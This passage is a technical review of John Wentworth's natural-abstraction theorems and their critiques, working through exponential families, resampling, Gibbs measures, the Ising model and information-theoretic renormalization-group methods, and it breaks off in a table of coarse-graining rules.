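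Older work covers dependent data too. In *Characterizing Mixtures of Processes by Summarizing Statistics*, a page in his online notebooks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi recommends Steffen Lauritzen's work on sufficiency and exponential families and a 1980 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. Under the theorem, a process that keeps returning to its starting state must be a mixture of Markov chains if any two sequences with the same start and the same number of each kind of transition are equally probable. The starting state and the transition counts are the summary, and for a finite set of states the Markov chains form an exponential family. Other statisticians have studied processes, including diffusions, whose likelihood keeps an exponential form of the same dimension however long one observes them.

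| Version of the theorem | Assumption about the data, given Θ | Exceptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Independent, same distribution, D < n | None | Restatement |
| Non-identical | Independent, distributions may differ | At most D | Extension, possibly anticipated in the 1960s |
| Network | Each variable interacts directly with few others | Fewer than k²D | Extension |

The identical version improves on the usual theorem mainly in how it is stated. Wentworth describes it as strictly stronger because it applies to a finite number of readings, but the classical argument from slopes already works with two readings and a one-number summary. The network version adds more, because it lets every part of the network follow a different law and bounds how many parts can lack the exponential form, whereas the older results on dependent data concern processes with a repeating structure.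 No earlier theorem in this literature appears to reach that conclusion. Under the classical assumptions, the network version reduces to the classical theorem with some possible exceptions, and symmetry between the readings rules those out.

### What if the summary is only approximate?

Real-world abstractions almost always lose some relevant information. Wentworth argued that small violations of the theorem's premises should cause only small violations of its conclusion, so an approximate summary should imply an approximately exponential-family distribution. He did not prove this, and the Cauchy family is a reason to doubt it.

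By a standard calculation, the value of θ that makes 1,000 Cauchy readings most probable preserves about 99.75% of their Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can locate a parameter. The loss is roughly the information in 2.5 readings, and it stays at that level as the sample grows. A large Cauchy sample thus has an excellent one-number summary even though it has no exact summary of fixed size. Exponential families can approximate the Cauchy family for centres very close to the true one, but the functions gᵢ that work there do not work across the full range of centres. An approximate version of the theorem would have to define the error in a way that handles such cases.

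### The hoped-for link with maximum entropy

Wentworth wanted the theorem to explain why abstractions resemble the quantities of statistical physics, such as temperature. The connection was to come from the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy (1957). The method, as Shalizi's notebook page *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* summarises it, is to take all the distributions compatible with the data and pick the one with the highest entropy. If the data fix the average of some function g(x), the result always has the exponential form. Suppose all one knows about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 rather than a fair die's 3.5. The principle makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face below it, so a six has a probability of 0.35 and a one 0.05. For the molecules of a gas with a fixed average energy, the result is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability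 of a state falls exponentially with its energy, at a rate set by the temperature.

In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth proposed that most real systems follow the same pattern. Let X_L be a system's detailed state and X_H its natural abstractions. The hoped-for form, as *Maxent and Abstractions* gives it, is

P(X_L | X_H) = P(X_L) · exp(λ(X_H)·Σ fᵢ) / Z.

Each fᵢ depends only on one variable and its parents, and the list λ(X_H) contains the same information as the abstractions. A temperature would be one entry in such a list. If the proposal had worked, abstractions would have been much easier to compute and to compute with, because a sum of local terms is simple to update.

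The exponential-family form is informative only if the list is short and the terms are local. Without those limits, almost any distribution has maximum entropy under suitably chosen constraints. A Cauchy distribution centred on zero, for instance, has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same average of log(1 + x²). Matching a large-scale measurement also doesn't determine the small-scale distribution. *KPD is a weak obstruction* gives the example of a sheet of graphene made from two carbon isotopes. Weighing the sheet gives the overall share of each isotope, but models that match that share can differ in how often a given mix occurs within a single cell of the lattice. Maximum entropy selects one of these models, and only a finer measurement can show whether it is right.

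Wentworth had two partial arguments for his proposal. One began with the telephone theorem. An observer's beliefs about a source at one layer are averages of the beliefs possible at the layer before, and averaging tends to spread probability out. Beliefs should therefore approach maximum entropy, subject to whatever the chain conserves. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer for small systems. It also could not show that the conserved quantities were sums of local terms, because a chain has only one direction and does not describe how information spreads through space.

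The more promising argument used the generalized theorem directly. Wentworth took Θ to be the final state of a resampling process and G to be the information that the process conserves. To apply the theorem, he needed G to be low-dimensional and the distribution of the initial state given the final one to be as sparse as the original network. His proof of sparsity turned out to be wrong. Chan and colleagues report that by March 2023 he had no other evidence for the maximum-entropy claim in its stated form and thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. The error doesn't affect the generalized theorem, only the argument that natural abstractions satisfy its premises.

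### A small parameter does not supply a small summary

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found a more basic gap. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), which includes part of a conversation from about a year earlier, Soares argued that the theorem depends mostly on the existence of G, and that assuming G exists comes close to assuming the conclusion. For the gear, G is the rule that turns the motion of a patch of metal into an estimate of the rotation. Given such a rule, the exponential form follows easily. A theory of abstraction ought to explain why such rules exist so often and how to find them.

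Wentworth replied that, on his reading, the question was whether Θ was small. He thought that if a little information was enough to make distant parts of a system independent, a short summary would also be enough to capture what local observations reveal about that information. Soares disagreed, and the Cauchy family shows why he was right. Its parameter is a single number, and the readings are independent once that number is known, but an exact summary must keep every reading. The implication holds only in the other direction. If G has D dimensions and there are no exceptions, the distribution can depend on Θ only through the D numbers in f(Θ).

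Wentworth said he had failed to distinguish Θ from G, and agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". Soares also doubted that a Θ chosen to make distant things independent would suit real observations, which people often make close together.

The theorem is mathematically less circular than Soares's phrase suggests. Its premise allows G to be any smooth function of all the variables together, and it is not obvious that nearly all of the relevant information must then reduce to sums of local terms. But like the telephone theorem, it does not show that small summaries exist, which leaves a gap in its support for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

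A comment under *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* questions what the summaries are for. Someone who knows a person's posture and mood uses them to predict that person's next posture and mood, not the state of every cell. A summary used this way must contain enough information to predict its own future, which sufficiency for a fixed parameter does not guarantee.

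## Can redundant information be defined by resampling?

The summary given by the telephone theorem can depend on which sequence of blankets someone chooses. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth tried to remove that choice. He started from the idea that abstract information is repeated in many places, so it can still be recovered if any one of them is lost.

Suppose a researcher has the genomes of 1,000 people, throws one away and draws a replacement using only the other 999. At most positions the 999 are identical, so the new genome matches them. Where 10% of them carry a mutation, the new genome has about a 10% chance of carrying it. The replacement therefore restores the features that human genomes share, but not those unique to the discarded genome.

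The general procedure has three steps.

1. Draw starting values X⁰ = (X₁, …, Xₙ) from the joint distribution P.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value and draw a new one from P(Xᵢ | all the other variables).
3. Repeat step 2 without end, writing Xᵗ for the state after t redraws.

The redundant information is whatever the final state still reveals about the start:

RedInfo = I(X⁰; X^∞).

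X^∞ refers to the limit of the distribution P(Xᵗ | X⁰), since the values of Xᵗ themselves never settle. This limit, F(X⁰) = P(X^∞ | X⁰), is a minimal sufficient statistic of X⁰ for predicting X^∞, and Wentworth proposed it as the system's abstract information.

Resampling takes place within a probability model and doesn't change the actual genomes or gear. A commenter on Wentworth's post concluded that the resulting abstractions depend on who supplies the model. Replying to a related comment, Wentworth said that he was working with a "God's eye" model of the world, and that he expected an agent inside that world to be able to usefully measure only the world's natural abstractions.

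### Gibbs sampling read backwards

The procedure is Gibbs sampling, which Stuart and Donald Geman named in 1984. Statisticians must run a sampler until its starting point no longer matters, and the time this takes is called the mixing time. Slow mixing is a nuisance to them, but Wentworth, who pointed out the connection himself, treats whatever does not mix as the abstraction.

If there are finitely many possible states, standard Markov chain theory gives RedInfo exactly. The states divide into groups such that a series of single redraws can lead from any state to any other in its group, but never out of the group. In the long run, the sampler produces a fresh draw from P restricted to the starting group. It therefore preserves only the group's identity, so RedInfo is the entropy of the group's label.

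Wentworth's simplest example is a fair coin and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, the only possible states are heads with "H" and tails with "T". Redrawing either the coin or the record from the other restores its original value, so the two states form separate groups and RedInfo is 1 bit. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, all four combinations are possible and redraws connect them, so RedInfo is zero. When the redraws alternate between coin and record, the tenth new value matches the starting record 55.4% of the time and the thirtieth 50.06%.

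For two variables with finitely many values, RedInfo equals an older quantity, Gács–Körner common information. It is also discontinuous. RedInfo is zero even if the record is wrong only once in a trillion times, so that a trillion redraws pass on average before the first error. It is also zero for any finite model that gives every combination of values a positive probability. Models of warm matter usually do this, so under a literal reading of the definition, a gear has no redundant information.

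Wentworth knew this, and replied that mixing times often grow exponentially with the number of variables, so large models retain a great deal of information over any practical number of steps. He proposed studying infinitely large models, where the mixing time also becomes infinite.

The result can then depend on the order of the limits, as Wentworth's example of measuring a stick shows. Suppose 10,000 measurements of a stick each have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the length is also a variable, with no prior information about it. Redrawing the length puts it about 0.01 cm from the average measurement. Redrawing all the measurements puts their new average about 0.01 cm from the new length. One full round therefore moves the average by about 0.014 cm, and 5,000 rounds move it by about 1 cm. With n measurements, the drift after T rounds is proportional to √(T/n). The average never moves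 if n goes to infinity first, but all the information disappears if T goes to infinity first. Wentworth left this open, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

### What an infinite system conserves

The most general form of Wentworth's theorem is one he discussed with Soares in 2022. Take infinitely many variables, let F(X) contain everything that resampling conserves, and let f(X) be any function with finite entropy. For any sequence of distinct variables X_σ(1), X_σ(2), …, the claim is that

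I(f(X); X_σ(k), X_σ(k+1), … | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞.

For the gear, this would mean that someone who knows the rotation speed learns almost nothing about the jitter of one patch from patches far enough away. The entropy of f has to be finite because a function that listed every variable would always share information with the distant ones.

Wentworth's post sketches a proof of a version for nested Markov blankets. The sketch relies on the earlier sparsity claim that a system whose parts interact only with their neighbours keeps this local structure once X^∞ is known. That claim's proof turned out to be wrong, but the claim about distant variables still holds because it has a short proof that does not rely on the sparsity claim.

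Redrawing Xᵢ makes the expected value of any quantity equal to its average given the other variables. By a standard result about repeated averaging, endless random redraws preserve exactly the quantities that one can still compute when any single variable is left out. F contains all of these quantities. As k grows, each variable eventually drops out of the sequence that starts at the kth variable. Anything that F and this sequence together determine for every k can therefore be computed without any single variable, so F already contains it. Lévy's downward theorem then implies that the probabilities of f given F and the distant variables converge to its probabilities given F alone. With finite entropy, the convergence also holds for information measured in bits. This proves the theorem from textbook probability, without assuming a graph or locality.

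Mathematical physicists reached nearly the same result in the late 1960s. The usual Boltzmann formula cannot define probabilities for an infinite system, because the total energy is infinite. Roland Dobrushin, and independently Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle, defined them through finite regions instead. A distribution is a Gibbs measure if the probabilities for every finite region, given everything outside it, follow the Boltzmann formula. Equivalently, resampling any finite region by that formula leaves the distribution unchanged.

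One set of interactions may allow several Gibbs measures. Hans-Otto Georgii's textbook *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions* shows that each is a unique mixture of pure ones, which physicists call phases. The tail, meaning the information that can be computed from outside any finite region, however large, identifies the phase. Within a phase, the dependence between a finite region and everything beyond a given distance vanishes as that distance grows, so conditioning on the tail leaves only short-range correlation. Wentworth reaches the same conclusion but states it in bits rather than probabilities.

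The two theories coincide when every finite region can take any combination of values, whatever lies outside it. In that case, a quantity that no single redraw can change cannot be changed by any finite number of redraws, so it belongs to the tail. Hard constraints make the theories differ. Suppose a system consists of infinitely many fair coins, each with one exact copy. Redrawing one variable at a time conserves every coin's value, because the copy restores it, but the tail contains no information. Chan and colleagues gave a finite version of this example. Wentworth's remedy is to redraw several variables at once. If the procedure may redraw any finite set, the conserved information is exactly the tail. In a finite system, researchers must choose how many variables to redraw, since redrawing all of them would conserve nothing.

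RedInfo also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles lie at random points on a line, either both between 0 and 1 or both between −1 and 0, with equal probability. Redrawing one position at a time never changes the side they are on, so RedInfo is 1 bit. If the particles are instead described by their midpoint and the distance and direction from one to the other, redrawing the midpoint can move both across zero together, and RedInfo falls to zero. Chan and colleagues raised this problem, noting that physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth answered that locality favours some variables, because no sensible description mixes together distant patches of space. That excludes many odd choices, but it hardly excludes the midpoint of two neighbouring particles, and Chan and colleagues remained sceptical.

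### A magnet that keeps one bit

The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, illustrates the role of infinity. Each site of a square lattice has a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align. At a temperature of 2, which is below the model's critical temperature of about 2.27 in the usual units, a spin with four upward neighbours has a 98.2% probability of pointing up when resampled. The probability is 88.1% with three upward neighbours and 50% with two. These rules favour neither direction overall, but by Lars Onsager's formula for the magnetisation, about 95.6% of the spins in a large lattice will typically point the same way.

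On a finite lattice, every arrangement has a positive probability, so resampling eventually reverses the majority and erases all information about its original direction. For a square with L spins on each side and free edges, the time this takes grows roughly as exp(0.228L) sweeps, where a sweep redraws each spin once on average. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, that is about 8 billion sweeps for L = 100 and 10⁹⁹ for L = 1,000.

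On an infinite lattice, the wait is infinite. Michael Aizenman and Yasunari Higuchi independently showed around 1980 that every Gibbs measure of the two-dimensional model is a mixture of two phases, one mostly up and one mostly down. If the two phases are equally likely, the tail contains exactly one bit of information, which is the direction of the majority.

| At temperature 2 | Information conserved forever | Information two distant spins share | Information they share once the conserved part is known |
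|---|---|---|---|
| Large finite lattice | 0 bits | About 0.58 bits | About 0.58 bits |
| Infinite lattice | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |

Above the critical temperature there is only one phase, and resampling conserves nothing even on the infinite lattice. Neighbouring spins still influence each other, but the influence dies out with distance.

The conserved information in this example does not include the temperature, because the model fixes it in advance. If P left the temperature uncertain, it could be inferred from the average alignment of neighbours in an infinite lattice, and resampling would preserve it along with the direction. The abstractions therefore depend partly on which quantities are uncertain in the model.

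The conserved information can also be much larger than one bit. In the three-dimensional model at low temperature, Dobrushin found further phases in 1972, with spins mostly up on one side of a flat boundary and mostly down on the other. Resampling an infinite lattice never moves the boundary to another height. If there are 1,024 equally likely heights, the lattice conserves 10 bits, and this number can grow without limit as more heights are allowed. The commenter under *Abstractions as Redundant Information* who thought that the abstractions depend on whoever supplies the model also objected that Wentworth had not shown that a small F exists in any realistic setting. The theorem holds whatever the size of F, so it doesn't show that a small one exists.

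### There are only finitely many windows

Soares mainly objected that the theorem applied only to infinitely many variables. He wanted to know what makes "window" a natural concept, and Wentworth proposed that one can infer many properties of a window, such as its usual size and tint, from other windows. When Soares tried to construct small examples, he found that the theorem implied nothing about them. He also found an infinite example in which the mutual information differed from the limit of its values in finite approximations, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. Soares asked how the result could then apply to windows, since there are only finitely many.

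The same jump occurs in the magnet. On every finite lattice, however large, F is a constant, so conditioning on it removes none of the 0.58 bits that distant spins share. On the infinite lattice, F is the direction of the majority, and conditioning on it removes all 0.58 bits. Physicists often take infinite limits, usually because the limit approximates large finite systems. Soares complained that this theorem instead gives a result at infinity and nothing interesting about any finite case.

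The critic thought someone could probably repair the theorem. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. Chan and colleagues had made the same point with the example of a gear, whose speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy.

The magnet also suggests a possible repair. On the lattice with 100 spins on each side, a thousand sweeps erase most local detail but are very unlikely to reverse the majority. I(X⁰; Xᵗ) therefore falls quickly to about 1 bit and stays there for billions of sweeps. Physicists call such long-lived states metastable. A definition based on this plateau would give the right answer for a finite magnet, but it would have to specify how long and how flat a plateau must be. Systems with processes on many timescales may have several plateaus or none.

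Wentworth's lightcone theorem of 2023 is exact for finite systems. It applies when each step redraws only variables that are not neighbours, using the values next to them, so that influence travels at most one link of the network per step. After T steps, any two sets of variables at least 2T links apart are independent given the starting state X⁰. In the magnet, alternate steps can redraw the black and white squares of a checkerboard. After 50 steps, spins 100 links apart share no source of influence except X⁰.

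This independence follows almost immediately from the limit on speed, and Wentworth agreed that the result was fairly obvious once one knew to look for it. The drawback is that the summary is large, since X⁰ describes the entire system. Wentworth hoped to replace X⁰ with a compact approximation of the part that still matters after T steps, P(Xᵀ | X⁰). This requires a T large enough for noise to erase the detail in X⁰ but small enough for 2T to remain a useful distance. Whether such a T exists depends on the system.

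### Minimal latents

In December 2022, Wentworth approached the problem from the observer's side. Someone who has seen many trees might explain their similarities with a latent, the general facts about trees, such that individual trees are independent of one another once those facts are known. Many latents would do this, including a complete list of every tree, which would leave nothing uncertain. Wentworth looked for the smallest latent that would.

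The observed variables X are independent given a minimal latent Λ*. Any other latent Λ that makes them independent contains all the information that Λ* has about them, which can be written as the Markov chain Λ* → Λ → X.

Wentworth's informal argument connects this definition with resampling by taking the values of all the variables except Xᵢ as a latent. Given this latent, only Xᵢ is uncertain, so the variables are trivially independent. The minimal latent Λ* can contain no information about X that this latent lacks, so none of its information about X is lost when Xᵢ is discarded. Since this is true for every i, resampling also preserves that information, all of which must therefore be a function of F.

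The argument shows where a minimal latent would have to be, but not that one exists. Wentworth found that one exists exactly when the variables are independent given F. The two dials that each show a gear's speed correctly 90% of the time fail this test. All four combinations of readings are possible, so resampling conserves nothing, yet the dials share 0.320 bits of information. The dials are independent given any one of the gear's speed, the first dial's reading, or the second's, but no latent contained in all three makes them independent.

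Wentworth therefore weakened the requirement for infinite systems so that, given the latent, any finite set of variables need only be approximately independent of all but finitely many others. Neighbouring spins in the magnet can then remain dependent, and the direction of the majority meets the requirement. Wentworth sketched a proof for systems where each variable interacts with a limited number of neighbours. He expected the result to hold without that restriction but had no proof, and invited others to find one.

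The argument behind Kolmogorov's zero–one law proves that the tail is the minimal latent, with or without locality, if each variable has finite entropy and the condition holds for every level of approximation with the distant variables taken together. Suppose a latent Λ meets the condition. Given Λ, any event in the tail is independent of every finite set of variables, because it can be computed from variables arbitrarily far out. It is therefore independent of the whole system, including itself, so its probability given Λ must be 0 or 1. This means Λ determines the tail. The tail also meets the condition, by the same reasoning that proved the theorem about distant variables, so it is the minimal latent, and this result too is a corollary.

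The limits in the telephone theorem are functions of the tail because nested blankets do not overlap. Redrawing one variable therefore changes at most one blanket, and a limit does not depend on any single blanket. This gives the single summary that Wentworth wanted. For the house with two antennas, idealised as an infinite system, F contains both *The Simpsons* and the heart rates, whichever way an observer's blankets advance. An observer to the north receives only part of F, so F may be much larger than the summary any one observer needs.

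Wentworth regarded the agreement between different formulations as strong evidence that he was on the right track. The agreement does show that the idea is robust to the choice of formulation, but it arises largely because they all define abstraction by what remains after discarding any finite part of an infinite system. They also share the same weakness when applied to a world with finitely many trees.

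### Redundancy about a chosen target

Other fields measure redundancy in finite systems, usually by specifying what the information is about. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it divides I(X₁,X₂;Y) into information that both sources provide, information that only X₁ provides, information that only X₂ provides, and synergy, which is available only from the two together. If Y records whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone provides any information about Y, so the whole bit is synergy.

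Mutual information gives three equations for these four quantities, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of redundancy. For each value of the target, Williams and Beer's measure takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about it, then averages over the values. For the two dials and the gear, it gives 0.531 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits of synergy and no information unique to either dial, whereas resampling the same two dials gives zero redundancy.

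If the sources are two independent fair coins and the target is the pair of their values, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the coins share no information. Later researchers proposed an identity axiom to exclude this result. It requires that when the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero for the coins.

Johannes Rauh, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues found that the identity axiom conflicts with another natural requirement, that no part of the decomposition be negative. In one example, two fair coins are independent, a third variable records whether they match, and the target is all three variables together. The target contains only 2 bits, since any two of the variables determine the third. Under the identity axiom, no two single variables have any redundant information about the target. But each variable's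 bit is also available from the other two together, which creates three separate parts of 1 bit each. These add up to 3 bits, so some other part must be negative.

Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he did not find this approach useful for his purposes because it concerns small systems. He doubted that any definition of redundancy could have the properties he wanted in such systems, and the conflict between the axioms partly supports this doubt. He looked instead for properties that appear when there are many sources.

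Chan and colleagues sketched an unpublished result in which one starts with n sources and repeatedly removes the one whose removal loses the most information about a target Y. The total loss cannot exceed H(Y), so at some stage removing any single remaining source loses at most H(Y)/n bits. With a 20-bit target and 1,000 sources, that is 0.02 bits. The result holds for any finite n, but the remaining sources may contain no information about Y. If Y is the parity of 1,000 fair coins, removing the first coin destroys all the information about Y, so the other coins count as redundant only because there is none left to lose.

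The physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism uses redundancy to explain why observers agree about everyday objects. A quantum system constantly leaves records of itself in its surroundings. People who look at a dust grain intercept different photons but agree about its position because each batch contains the same record. Zurek and Jess Riedel calculated that sunlight falling on a grain of dust for a microsecond would make about 100 million copies of its location.

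Zurek measures redundancy by counting the separate fragments of the environment that each supply all the information about the system except for a permitted shortfall δ. This count works well for finite systems, such as a million-spin lattice of the magnet, for which RedInfo is zero. A single spin matches the majority 95.6% of the time, and five widely separated spins together give more than 99% of the available bit. The lattice contains 200,000 such groups, so with δ = 1% the majority direction has a redundancy of about 200,000.

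Fernando Brandão, Marco Piani and Paweł Horodecki also proved a theorem about agreement in this field in 2015. They showed that when a quantum system spreads information into many parts of its environment, most of those parts can carry information about only one measurement of the system, and it is the same measurement for each part. This comes closer to convergence between observers than any of the resampling results. However, it depends on quantum limits on copying that do not apply to classical information. Like partial information decomposition, it also starts with a system that someone has already singled out, whereas resampling was meant to find the equivalent of the dust grain's position without a prior choice of what to look for.

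## How much does the renormalization group already say about abstraction?

The theorems discussed so far concern what survives at an infinite distance or after endless resampling. They do not give a rate of loss or show that the surviving summary is small. The renormalization group, a method from physics, covers intermediate distances. Kenneth Wilson developed it in the early 1970s from Leo Kadanoff's idea of grouping spins into blocks. Each step coarse-grains the model, replacing its description with one that has fewer variables, and works out the laws that govern what remains.

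### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a line of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K·(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)).

The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to align, and it rises as the temperature falls. Suppose we want a description that uses only the odd-numbered spins. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so we can remove it by adding up the contributions of its two possible values:

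exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)).

This equals 2 cosh(2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would give A·exp(K′) and A·exp(−K′) instead, where A is a constant. The two descriptions match if exp(2K′) = cosh(2K), which is equivalent to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with a weaker coupling. If K is 1, then tanh K is 0.762, its square is 0.580, and K′ is about 0.66. Physicists call this step decimation, and it can be repeated on the new chain. The correlation between neighbouring spins is tanh K, so they agree with probability (1 + tanh K)/2.

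| Original distance between neighbours | Coupling K | Chance that neighbours agree | Information they share (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79.0% | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 66.8% | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 55.7% | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |

The chain of clerks who each make errors 10% of the time is the same model with K = 1.10. Removing every second spin amounts to skipping every second Markov blanket, which leaves the telephone theorem's limit unchanged at zero bits for this chain. The calculation also shows how fast the chain approaches that limit.

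The sequence of couplings is called a flow, and a fixed point is a value that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has two fixed points: K = 0, where the spins are independent, and K = ∞, where they all align. Every finite K flows to zero, but a large one does so slowly. If K starts at 10, each step at first lowers it by only about 0.35. It reaches 1 after 26 steps, when neighbouring spins are 67 million places apart in the original chain.

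The flow treats finite distances better than the infinite limits do. In the chain with K = 10, a spin's direction matters a million places away but not ten billion places away, and the flow gives the distance at which it stops mattering.

A quantity is relevant at a fixed point if small departures from its fixed-point value grow with each step, and irrelevant if they shrink. Near K = ∞, the small chance that two neighbours disagree is relevant because it roughly doubles at each step. Near K = 0, a weak coupling is irrelevant because each step squares the small correlation between neighbours.

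The two-dimensional magnet has a third fixed point, at its critical temperature. As one removes detail, only two kinds of departure from this point grow, a change in temperature and an external magnetic field. Other details, such as whether the lattice is square or triangular, shift the critical temperature but otherwise fade. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class and share the same critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a critical point. One exponent, ν, describes how the range of correlations grows as the temperature approaches its critical value. In the two-dimensional magnet ν is 1, so halving the departure from the critical temperature doubles the range. In three dimensions ν is about 0.63, both for magnets with one preferred axis and for fluids at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Halving the departure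 multiplies the range by about 1.55 in both, although one consists of atomic magnets and the other of moving molecules.

### What Wentworth takes from physics

Wentworth never mentions renormalization in his AXRP interview, although it looks like an obvious source for a theory of abstraction. He draws instead on chaos and the exponential-family distributions of statistical mechanics. In his example of billiard balls, each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. Twenty collisions therefore multiply the error about a million times, and an observer with imperfect measurements soon has no idea where the balls are. Chaos explains how information is lost over time in a moving system. In the Ising calculation, which involves neither motion nor chaos, information is lost through random disagreement between neighbouring spins.

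In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth presents the existence of low-dimensional summaries as an empirical finding. He adds that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. Renormalization offers a reason why such summaries exist in some systems, because irrelevant quantities shrink and only a few relevant ones remain.

However, the few numbers that remain describe the law of the system, not its state. Coarse-graining a 128-by-128 lattice three times, halving its width each time, reduces it from 16,384 spins to 256. A handful of couplings may describe the probabilities of those 256 spins very well, but recording which way each spin points still takes up to 256 bits. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires small summaries of states, such as the speed of a particular gear. Soares's objection to the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem,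 that a small parameter does not provide a small summary, therefore also applies to renormalization.

Physicists working on renormalization for its own sake have come closer to the programme's question. Their problem was which variables to keep.

### Which variables should a summary keep?

Decimation works neatly in one dimension because each removed spin has only two neighbours. On a square lattice it has four, and removing it creates interactions among all of them. At the critical temperature, where K is 0.44, removing every second spin in a checkerboard pattern leaves a coupling of 0.27 between the nearest remaining spins. It also creates a coupling of 0.14 between more distant spins and a term of −0.036 that involves four spins at once. The next step must include all these interactions, and it creates more. A better choice of variables would keep the interactions simple, but for decades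 physicists had to rely on their intuition about each system to find it.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a general rule for choosing a new variable H to represent a block of variables V. H should be the function of V, possibly with some randomness, that maximises the mutual information I(H;E), where E is the surroundings beyond a buffer zone around the block. Without the buffer, H might capture correlations that extend only to the next spin.

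They implemented the rule with three restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple neural networks with one visible layer and one hidden layer. Two of the networks learned the probabilities of the block and its surroundings from sample arrangements, and the third learned H. The networks received no energy function or other knowledge of the physics.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel first tested the method on the two-dimensional Ising model. With blocks of four spins and a single hidden unit, the trained unit gave equal weight to all four, so their average decided its direction. This is the block spin that Kadanoff had proposed. By applying the method repeatedly to a 128-by-128 lattice, they reproduced the flow away from the critical point, located the critical temperature to within 1%, and estimated ν as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1. The estimate excludes the value of 0.5 that the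 simplest theory of magnets predicts, but it is not a demanding test of the method. The "distant" spins in these experiments were also fairly close to the block, because they limited the block, buffer and surroundings together to a window three times as wide as the block to save computing time.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's second system, the dimer model, was harder. In this model, every point of a lattice pairs up with exactly one of its neighbours, and all complete pairings are equally likely. The variables that matter over long distances behave like the components of an electric field and look nothing like the pairs themselves. Physicists had already found these fields through a chain of mathematical mappings, and the trained network's weights matched them. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of extra spins that were strongly correlated with each other but independent of everything else.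 The network gave these spins zero weight, even though they formed a conspicuous local pattern.

They then compared this result with a restricted Boltzmann machine trained in the usual way, by minimizing the KL divergence between its distribution and that of the data. On the dimer model, the features it learned were orthogonal to the electric fields. Two networks of the same type can learn entirely different features from the same system if one is trained to reproduce the data and the other to predict distant surroundings. This supports the idea that information at a distance identifies physically meaningful variables, but it also shows that ordinary training may not find them.

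### Do the best summaries give the simplest laws?

Koch-Janusz and Ringel expected their rule to produce simple interactions among the new variables, but had only an intuitive argument for this beyond one dimension. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, proved part of this by showing that coarse-graining does not increase the range of interactions if each new variable keeps all the information its block has about the surroundings. In one dimension, this is because the block separates the left side of the chain from the right. A summary that keeps everything the block reveals about both sides separates them too, so the new law needs no term that directly couples the two sides.

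The premise of full retention is rarely true. In a block of two spins, each spin carries information about its own side of the chain, and a single new spin cannot record both. At K = 0.1, with one buffer spin on each side, a short calculation shows that decimation keeps about 50% of the block's information about the surroundings. Yet decimation produces exactly nearest-neighbour interactions. Full retention is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a simple law, as Lenggenhager and colleagues pointed out.

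They had no proof for rules that keep only some of the information, so they calculated the effects of a range of rules for turning two spins of the chain into one. In general, the rules that kept more information produced weaker long-range and many-spin interactions. Majority rule, which copies the two spins if they agree and picks at random if they don't, did worst. By the same calculation, it keeps only about 30% of the information. The sum of two spins has three possible values, so a single spin cannot represent it without loss. In two dimensions the ranking reverses, and majority rule on blocks of four is better than decimation. The team found a similar link between information and simplicity in a disordered chain, where the couplings vary randomly from place to place.

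Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, challenged the focus on distant surroundings. Divide the system into a block A, the boundary B of spins next to it, and everything else, C. Once B is known, A is independent of C, so a summary A′ of the block cannot acquire a direct coupling to C. Nor can summarising A create a coupling between two parts of C. New couplings can appear only within B. For a one-dimensional chain whose boundary has a left part and a right part, Bertoni and Renes proved that

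I(B_left; B_right | A′) ≤ I(A;B) − I(A′;B).

The left-hand side measures how strongly the two parts of the boundary depend on each other once the summary is known. The right-hand side is the information about the boundary that the summary loses. To keep new couplings weak, a summary should therefore preserve information about its immediate neighbours rather than about distant spins. These two goals overlap because A′ carries information about C only through B, so I(A′;C) cannot exceed I(A′;B). They are still different goals, and Bertoni and Renes left open when the same summary achieves both. A small loss of information also doesn't strictly guarantee small couplings, and they called for further work on the approximate case.

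They tested their criterion on the two-dimensional Ising model by trying all 65,536 deterministic rules for turning a two-by-two block of spins into one spin. Probabilistic rules cannot beat the best deterministic rule, because mutual information is a convex function of the rule. The best rule depended on the temperature.

| Temperature, relative to the critical temperature | Best one-spin summary of four spins |
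|---|---|
| Above 2.8 | Copy one of the spins |
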